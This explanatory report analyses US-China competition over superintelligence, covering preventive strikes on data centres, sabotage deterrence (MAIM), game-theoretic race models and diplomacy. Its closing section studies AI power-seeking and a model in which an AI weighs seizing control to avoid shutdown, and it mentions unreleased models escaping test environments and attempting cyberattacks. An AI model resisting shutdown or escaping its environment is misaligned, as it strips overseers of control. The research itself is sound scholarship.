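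It has become less safe to assume that officials will dismiss the danger. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, urged the US government to study how it might keep China from reaching AGI first, including by military strikes on data centres. He proposed only that the government study these options, but he is a former White House official at an established think tank. Once a rival knows that such plans exist, it has another reason to speed up or hide its work.

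Rendall and colleagues also accept that a government might risk nuclear war, as Washington did over Cuba in 1962, if the alternative were to let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. *The Manhattan Trap* explains that such a government would have to strike before the rival finished building superintelligence, and might expect a limited cyber or conventional attack to lead only to a limited war.

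*The Manhattan Trap* identifies three situations in which a state could race to build superintelligence without provoking an attack: its rivals don't realise what superintelligence would mean, they don't know about the project, or they think they can still win. A project of this size is unlikely to stay secret, and anyone who justifies the race by the importance of superintelligence can hardly assume that rivals will overlook it. That leaves a close race, which gives each side some protection from attack only while both think they can win, which one breakthrough could change.

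A state can also make itself a less tempting target. The RAND analysis that Clark quotes recommends dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no single strike could stop AI development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience reduces what an attacker can gain and does not directly threaten anyone, so it should worsen the security dilemma less than new weapons would.

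### When both sides would share the disaster

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, argues that even a great danger won't make both sides slow down on their own if the disaster would hit both, whoever caused it. Tan studies when to deploy AGI, in a race where the winner takes nearly everything and early deployment could end in catastrophe.

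Suppose a state that deploys first has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 300. Its expected payoff is 70 − 90 = −20. If it waits and the rival deploys, it has no chance of the prize but faces the same risk of disaster, so its expected payoff is −90. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. If each side would lose 3,000 in the disaster, the expected payoffs are −830 and −900. Deploying is still better by 70, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same whichever side deploys.

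Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss. The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments carry an expected loss while the incentive to go first stays the same. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not stop the race. Sharing the prize could stop it, because neither side would gain by being first if the winner in this example had to give up half. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, although nobody could collect compensation after a true catastrophe.

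The result assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Suppose instead that the rival might wait too, and that both sides get nothing if neither deploys. If a disaster would mean a loss of 300, waiting is better only when the chance that the rival waits exceeds 78 per cent, but if the loss would be 3,000, a chance of 8 per cent is enough. In this case, a bigger disaster does encourage restraint. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND model, states choose before the race is under way, and cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control of AGI outweighs the advantage of being first.

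Tan's argument also does not extend easily from deployment to attack. A state that does not attack avoids the nuclear war its attack might have caused, so the harm from that war does not cancel out unless the state expects its rival to strike anyway.

*The Manhattan Trap* also focuses on whether a rival can be expected to wait. Katzke and Futerman say that states face a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma many people assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, but races if it expects the other to race. They think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma because even the winner of a race could face war, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home.

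Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race, while if only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 15 instead of 6, each would race whatever it expected the other to do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute is therefore largely about how much a state could gain by getting superintelligence alone.

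Katzke and Futerman hope that inspections can provide the trust that rivals lack. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, as in past cases where inspections worked. Vaynman and Volpe take nearly the opposite view of AI in general. Both views can be right if superintelligence requires a huge dedicated project, but not if it emerges from the same data centres that run commercial services.

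Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that restraint is hardest when rivals are evenly matched. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the two are close, reducing safety precautions can decide who wins, so both tend to race. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause because its lead allows it to, while the other may keep racing in the hope of overtaking it. If both think that losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest.

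In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is also easier if the winner gains less or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. They point to expert statements and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear losing control. This evidence shows concern, but not that a government would accept second place because of it. Taken together with *The Manhattan Trap*, their result implies that parity makes an attack less tempting, because neither side has yet lost, but makes racing more tempting, because either side could still win.

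### Reassuring a rival

A state that expects to pull ahead could try to convince its rivals that it will leave them alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might do this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI makes it easy to do so. The United States would gain too, because a preventive war with a near-equal would severely damage it even if it won.

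Restraint might avert a war without removing all of a rival's doubts. A rival might be unsure whether AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it sees a 12.5 per cent chance of disaster. Reassurance that lowers the chance of the United States using its advantage this way to 20 per cent brings the total down to 5 per cent, which might be too little to justify a war. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise of restraint may not have to last for ever.

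In the bargaining example, a modest promise from the rival could be enough to prevent an attack. The state whose chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.4 attacks because it expects only 0.3 of the prize each year from then on. It would choose peace if it could count on slightly more than a third. But if its chance were going to fall to 0.1, the rival would have no need to leave it anything, and the state would depend on the promise for the whole third.

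Patell and Guest call this difficulty the power shift problem. A promise has to hold after the state that made it has become far stronger, when penalties that matter today may be trivial. A government that would lose 50 by breaking a promise will keep it if it would gain 20 by breaking it, but not if it would gain 500. An aggressive government could therefore act with restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then attack. Public pledges are especially weak, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited.

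The type shift problem is that intentions change. A president who sincerely means to respect China's independence cannot guarantee that the next one will, and leaders may become more ambitious as domination becomes more achievable. Most theories of signalling assume instead that a state is either aggressive or not and stays that way. Even a signal that perfectly revealed a government's present intentions might not reassure a rival that has to live with its successors.

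Patell and Guest suggest measures the United States could begin now, including diplomacy, rules for how officials use powerful AI, and instructions in an AI model's specification to respect other countries' sovereignty. Rivals may judge the government and AI companies by each other's conduct. For example, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

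The most convincing measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make it difficult or impossible to attack a rival's independence. Such a guarantee would still hold if the government that gave it changed its mind or became much stronger. But some of the mechanisms they consider depend on technology that does not yet exist, and a state would have to give up its advantage before it knew whether its rival would do the same. The United States made a more limited sacrifice of this kind during the Cold War, when it at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

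## Threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

Reassurance works only if the leading state will give up some of its advantage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced it as a form of deterrence in which states use sabotage to stop any rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

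### The case for MAIM

If only one state had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons faster than others could respond, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* points out that this includes states with little chance of winning the race, such as Russia.

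The most dangerous step would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. A small lead could then grow very quickly.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja explain why they think sabotage would be feasible. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race can hardly spare.

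Fear and opportunity alone could lead to a series of panicky attacks, so the proposal adds measures to make the threat more predictable. States would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable. They would set out an escalation ladder of responses, from covert interference to open attack, so that a rival could back down early. They would build data centres away from cities, avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals became alarmed, and eventually accept inspections. The proposal is partly a prediction that states will sabotage dangerous projects and partly advice on how to make sabotage less likely to cause a war.

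MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it is finished. David Abecassis's essay *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, classifies this as denial. The threat becomes punishment at higher levels of escalation, where the targets may have nothing to do with AI.

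Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The table gives the probability of each claim, assuming the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to become almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
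| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more. The result is sensitive to small changes in judgement. It would be 15 per cent if each probability were ten percentage points lower, and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher.

### Seeing the project

A state cannot threaten a project it does not know about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that tracking chips and data centres is not enough, because better algorithms can bring sudden progress without a visible change in hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and AI developers with R1, a model that cost far less to build than its American competitors' models. Progress may also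 come faster than spies can report it, and there may be a dozen or more laboratories to watch.

A state that misreads the evidence may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that it is about to pull ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service.

If dangerous projects are rare, even a good intelligence service will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that the rival has such a project, and that the service would detect it 90 per cent of the time but would also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct. If it raised false alarms in only 1 per cent of those years, 83 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A government might attack on much weaker evidence if it believed that missing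 a real project would let the rival dominate it permanently.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race, which would cause the same fears even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead demand inspections with a threat unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

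Watching an equal is harder than watching a weaker rival, because an equal is better at hiding and at catching spies. China has come close to the United States in AI with far fewer chips, so counting its chips is a poor way to measure its progress. Arnold thinks China can infiltrate American laboratories more easily than the United States can infiltrate Chinese ones, partly because the Chinese government faces fewer limits on surveillance at home. Two rivals with equally good AI could therefore have very different reasons to panic.

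Spying may sometimes reduce the need for sabotage. Delaney notes that if China can keep stealing American models, it may never fall far enough behind to feel threatened, although its shortage of chips could still leave it at a disadvantage.

### Agreeing on what crosses the line

MAIM needs a red line, a point beyond which a project will provoke sabotage. Hendrycks proposes intelligence recursion, for example thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. Abecassis replies that this is about as late as a state could react. A laboratory can move in small steps from research that people do with AI's help to research that AI does alone, an approach strategists call salami slicing. If AI did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research now and five percentage points more each quarter, it would be doing all of it within two years, and no single quarter's increase would give a rival an obvious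 reason to attack.

An earlier line would also be hard to draw. Training a model to be a better programmer also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the company intends that. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would have to make the same predictions without the developers' access to the model.

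Officials would also have to agree among themselves. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

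Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. States could clarify their limits through regular talks and use early, minor sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

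The cyberattack example supports the claim that a vague threat can deter an extreme act. It applies less well to AI research, because a government knows when it is attacking a power grid but may not know when its own companies' ordinary work has become intolerable to a rival. By October 2026 some researchers thought the early stages of AI improving AI were visible, and the work had continued.

Equal rivals should find it easier to agree on a line that binds both sides, because neither has a lead to lose if both stop. A leader may still prefer a line that it has not reached and its rival will not reach for some time, because it can then keep its advantage.

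### Being able to stop it

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers monitor models closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Their hardware may be spread across many places, with different designs and operators, and an operator who notices an attack can switch the machines off before it spreads. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept advancing, though more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or military strikes halted AI development, but the number of games was small.

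Open attack has a similar problem. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might also be able to prevent the attack, so each state has a reason to hurry.

Critics at RAND, including Michael Mazarr, also pointed out that a state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is then sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and an attempt costs 5. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth 75 on average. If sabotage cuts the chance to 40 per cent, it is still worth 35. Sabotage would have to cut the chance below 5 per cent to make the attempt not worth making. If it can't, the threat must include further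 punishment, which raises the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. Protecting a project against sabotage uses money and people that would otherwise go into research. If the threat applies mainly to recursion, a government may choose a safer method of development. A rival that keeps hardening its project and refuses to negotiate also reveals its intentions, which would help other states justify stronger action.

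This claim is weaker than the claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance. It is also more plausible, because American chip controls have made Chinese companies spend money and effort on workarounds without persuading them to stop. But hardening is ambiguous evidence of bad intentions, because a government that only wanted to protect its companies from sabotage would also harden them.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. By American estimates, the strikes of June 2025 delayed the programme by only about six months, even though Iran could do little to keep the attacking aircraft away. A rival of equal capability could defend its data centres, rebuild them and attack the other side's.

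On the other hand, a close rival may not need a long delay. China is only months behind the United States in AI, so the six-month delay in Delaney's second claim could let it catch up or take the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as a way to preserve the balance of power, but between near-equals, a setback large enough to matter can put the trailing side ahead, and the victim may conclude that the saboteur is making its own bid for dominance. Delaney accepts that China would probably provoke an American response if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, and suggests that China might agree to limit itself too.

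### Making the threat believable

Governments treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can work only if states change this view and are very confident that a rival's AI will let the rival dominate them. China might not be confident enough to attack, or the United States might dismiss a real threat as a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences.

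Both articles also question whether superintelligence would bring domination. Progress might be steady enough that nobody gets far ahead, the leader's models might be stolen, and nuclear weapons might remain an effective deterrent. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than others, so there would be no single moment when a rival must act or lose. He sees no sign so far that either government is thinking in terms of an approaching strategic defeat. CNAS likewise found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not a guiding goal for China's AI community as it is for Silicon Valley.

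Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it even when much less is at stake. Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to AI's importance as American ones. Attitudes can also change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, so today's small gap is not very reassuring.

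Whether a state would sabotage a rival therefore depends largely on how far apart it expects them to become. A commenter who defended MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that if both sides were confident of staying close throughout, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other. Parity thus weakens the threat while progress is gradual. The threat becomes more believable if research speeds up, but a state then has the least time to communicate it.

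Norms may already be shifting a little. Iran reportedly attacked data centres in Gulf states in March 2026. But those attacks came during a war and against countries without nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about whether a state would strike a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects in peacetime.

### Surviving the response

A state that carries out its threat risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and concealing its projects' progress.

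Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to show that vague threats can work. If the policy deters rivals from attacking the power grid, it might also deter them from attacking a large data centre. In that case, the example would support MAIM's claim about red lines but weaken its claim that states will act when a rival crosses them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A state disrupts a project because it sees a danger, not because someone has attacked it, so MAIM does not need a secure second strike. Nor does the victim have to know who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state regardless of who poses it. Anonymity helps a saboteur avoid revenge, but it also makes an attack a poor way to communicate a red line, because the victim may mistake it for an accident or blame the wrong country. A state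 that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to give up some anonymity.

Mazarr objects that nuclear deterrence was stable during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response to a threat. Arnold warns that if a state expects its rival to attack as soon as the state's own project looks close to success, the state has a reason to attack first, and the rival would know this.

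Mutual restraint under MAIM needs a kind of equality, because each side must be able to disrupt the other's project. If only the United States could do so, China would be obeying American orders, and nothing would restrain the United States. Their AI need not be equally good, however. Russia is far behind both countries, but Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it cannot compete in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in this position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

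### When both sides sabotage each other

MAIM succeeds if the threat is so convincing that nobody has to carry it out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each actually sabotages the other.

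The table illustrates this kind of game with invented payoffs for one country. Its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Sabotage | 5 | 2 |

Each country gains one unit more by sabotaging than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both therefore sabotage and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had held back. The outcome resembles the tabletop exercises, in which each side slowed the other down and neither stopped.

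Root then adds three complications: powerful new weapons that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish each other later. In the example, if each country threatened to answer any sabotage with permanent sabotage, both would hold back as long as they valued the next round at more than a third of the present one. A race to AGI might be different, partly because a breakthrough could end the game. If there were a 70 per cent chance of no next round, the next round would be worth less than a third of the present one, and the threat of later punishment would not deter sabotage.

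In the last version of the model, the danger from misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI builds up over time. Root finds that this could create the conditions for cooperation to limit who gets the technology. Suppose that in the example any sabotage also made both countries cut corners on safety, lowering each one's expected payoff by 2. A country that trusts its rival to hold back would then hold back too, because sabotage would yield 3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. But if the rival sabotages, holding back yields −1 and sabotage yields 0, so a country that distrusts its rival will still attack.

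The conclusion also depends on the model. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon), another RAND study, models countries as choosing whether to speed up their own work, not whether to damage a rival's. A country that only races can hope to win without risking retaliation for an attack.

### Preparing for extreme options

In a CNAS study, Jacob Stokes divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The danger of a preventive attack is likely greatest in the second phase. Stokes cautions that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. Critics see the same difficulty in MAIM's red lines.

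The study recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, opening diplomatic channels on AI with China, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. At an online event, Stokes said agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme action. The French technology site Developpez.com reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* that the study calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

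For a country that has just fallen behind, theft has an advantage over an attack because it can close the gap without destroying anything or depriving the leader of its AI. Theft works only if the country has the chips to run what it steals, and the leader may still retaliate.

The Chinese news site Guancha soon reported the proposal under the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which calls it "extremely reckless". According to the article, the proposal uses a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure. Advocates of MAIM could reply that a threat has to be public to deter anyone, but Chinese readers were not told what would provoke an attack or how China could avoid one, so the proposal gave China little reason to limit its projects.

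### Smaller demands and other ways to reduce the danger

Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and stopping them would leave a far larger margin for error. But states would have to give up, or at least postpone, many of the benefits of AI. An equally capable rival may also find this demand harder to accept, since it would restrict ordinary commercial AI as well as a bid for superintelligence.

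Another approach is to ask a rival for no more than one would do oneself. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose a deal to control the pace of AI development in both countries, with the threat of trade restrictions to encourage China to agree. They wrote this soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, following incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

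A modest threat can be enough if both sides accept limits. Suppose China would be worse off by 60 under a one-sided limit on AI and by 40 if it lost trade. It would refuse the limit. If the United States accepted the same limit, and the added security was worth 30 to China, China would be worse off by only 30 and would do better to agree. The American limit would also reassure China, because a country that is limiting its own AI is less able to exploit its rival's restraint.

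The United States has restricted trade with China many times, so a threat to do so again is more credible than a threat of missile strikes. But China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, as it did in 2025, and trade restrictions also hurt American companies. Each side would still need a way to check that the other was keeping to the limit on superintelligence development. Under trade pressure, however, a mistake about what the rival was doing would be much less likely to start a war.

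Mazarr proposes dropping the threat of attack. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Because promises alone would not create enough trust, the United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind, and make its AI industry and wider society more resilient. It would disperse, protect and back up its data centres, and keep the ability to retaliate after an attack.

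Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar approach, the "AGI Rideout" strategy, inspired by the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. They want the United States to build a more resilient AI industry and find ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster and keep its options open however AI develops.

These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. If dispersal meant that an attack delayed a project by a month instead of a year, a rival would have much less to gain by attacking, but it would also lose its means of stopping a secret bid for dominance. Resilience is therefore the better choice if the main danger is a war that starts from fear or error, while vulnerability is more useful if one side could suddenly leap ahead. Mazarr expects gradual progress, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja take a sudden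 leap seriously, which partly explains why they disagree about whether states should protect their data centres.

Delaney recommends investing in better verification whether or not one favours MAIM, because it would make an agreed pause possible and reduce the pressure on each side to break the agreement first. Verification matters especially between equals, since neither can rely on a comfortable lead if the other cheats.

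### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The two countries' leaders met three times in 2026. According to CNAS, they discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that when they met in Washington on 25 September, they agreed to continue an AI dialogue and to discuss a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, but reached no binding agreement. President Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", and President Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

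On 19 November they met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

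An incident channel would let a government explain that an escaped model or a failed data centre was an accident, which could prevent a hasty response. Neither side would learn from it how close the other was to superintelligence. The leaders also have no shared definition of superintelligence, so they are some way from agreeing on what each country should refrain from building.

Washington has kept up the pressure while negotiating with China. BigGo Finance reported that Washington tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as torn between bargaining over such controls and enforcing them strictly, and judged a middle course more likely than either. If Washington trades the controls for limits on AI, it will need another way to respond to Chinese violations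 of the deal.

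## When the rival is itself an AI system

If a government lost control of an advanced AI system, it could face a non-state rival that might have no territory to bomb and no people to frighten, and that might plan better than anyone trying to stop it. AI systems with different goals could also become rivals of each other. How well attacks and threats would work depends partly on whether an AI system would have any reason to fight.

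### Whether an AI would try to constrain its rivals

Many AI researchers expect instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as money, information and survival, because these help with almost any goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines whether this holds for power, defined as the ability to influence what happens. He proves that if one of two positions offers every possibility the other does and more, and so more power, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it.

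Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, and there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second. Neither position is more powerful overall, so a general tendency to seek power does not predict which one an agent will choose.

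Tarsney finds the prediction more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help them achieve almost any goal. It is less useful for agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power is risky. An agent with an equally capable rival is in a similar position.

Tarsney leaves open whether seeking power means disempowering others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not give way, as is already the case for an agent that fears a rival.

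In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents do not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money helps people achieve many goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument that AI systems would disempower humanity would have to show that they want power enough to accept a catastrophe to get it.

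Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They showed that most of the ways an agent could value the possible outcomes favour keeping options open. Shutdown leaves only one option, so most also favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies that counting possible values does not show which values training will produce. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding crimes to this list increases the number of possible values that favour a crime, but it does not make the person more likely to commit one.

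The count also depends on how we describe the options. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, the theorem would imply that most agents prefer to enter the network and never leave.

This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour from a count of possible goals. Thorstad's evidence that training will produce acceptable goals is weaker. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is a poor guide to what it will do as an agent, and some unreleased models escaped from their test environments in 2026. Constraining a rival is also a much smaller step than disempowering humanity, and an AI system might sabotage one competitor just to finish a task.

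In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AI system that humans might switch off would do better to seize control. Suppose the system receives a reward of 1 and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each period, and values each period at 99 per cent of the one before. Cooperating is then worth about 50 to it, and permanent safety from shutdown is worth 99. Seizing control is the better choice if the losses from doing so are less than about 49.

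Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which is unrealistic against an equally capable rival. In the table, the attempt may instead fail, failure leaves the system with nothing, and the attempt has no other downside.

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

In this model, a system with an even chance of winning would only narrowly prefer to hold back if its chance of being shut down were 1 per cent. A higher chance of shutdown makes fighting more attractive, because humans may shut the system down however well it behaves. In Schelling's terms, the threat comes without assurance. A system that expected shutdown only if it broke known rules would have more to lose by fighting.

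Saklakov also argues that peace cannot be stable if the system would lose nothing by seizing control, because humans who understand this will try to shut it down first. Training could remove the incentive to seize control if it gave the system values that made harming humans a great loss to it. But Saklakov relies on Turner's theorem to claim that most other systems would resist shutdown, so Thorstad's objection applies here too.

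### War between humans and AI of similar ability

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with those of humans. Even without a government of their own, loosely organised groups of these systems could wage something like a guerrilla war. Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model to argue that humans and AI would find it unusually hard to settle disputes without war.

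One obstacle to a settlement is disagreement about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If each side gives itself a 60 per cent chance of winning, each expects 48 per cent of the original total from war, and they can still find a split that both prefer. If each gives itself a 70 per cent chance, each expects 56 per cent, and no split can give both that much.

Developers measure AI with tests such as multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how to convert a score into a chance of victory. Humans have never fought a war against AI, so they have no precedent to learn from, and biological weapons may not affect software. Uncertainty would not prevent a bargain if both sides were unsure in the same way. But Goldstein expects humans and AI to analyse evidence differently, and expects many humans to assume that AI will always be docile and that humans are therefore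 certain to win. An AI system trained on human writing might judge humans more accurately than they judge it, but humans could still overestimate their own chances.

AI may also improve suddenly, which gives humans a motive for preventive attack. More data and computing power make models better, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI may speed up its own development. The two sides would probably argue over whether AI should be allowed to improve itself and whether humans should be allowed to keep an off switch, and any agreement on either would shift power. In Powell's model, states can bargain their way through a series of small shifts in power, which gives some reason for hope. Limits on the speed of improvement could therefore help if both sides could check them.

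If war began, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein thinks the two sides would face a trust dilemma, like the one Katzke and Futerman see in the race to superintelligence. Each side would do best if both fought a limited war, but would fight a total war if it expected the other to.

Human enemies have often settled on limits without talking, by stopping at an obvious line such as a river, a border or the use of nuclear weapons. Schelling called these lines focal points, and they work best when each side has similar things it wants the other to spare. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities.

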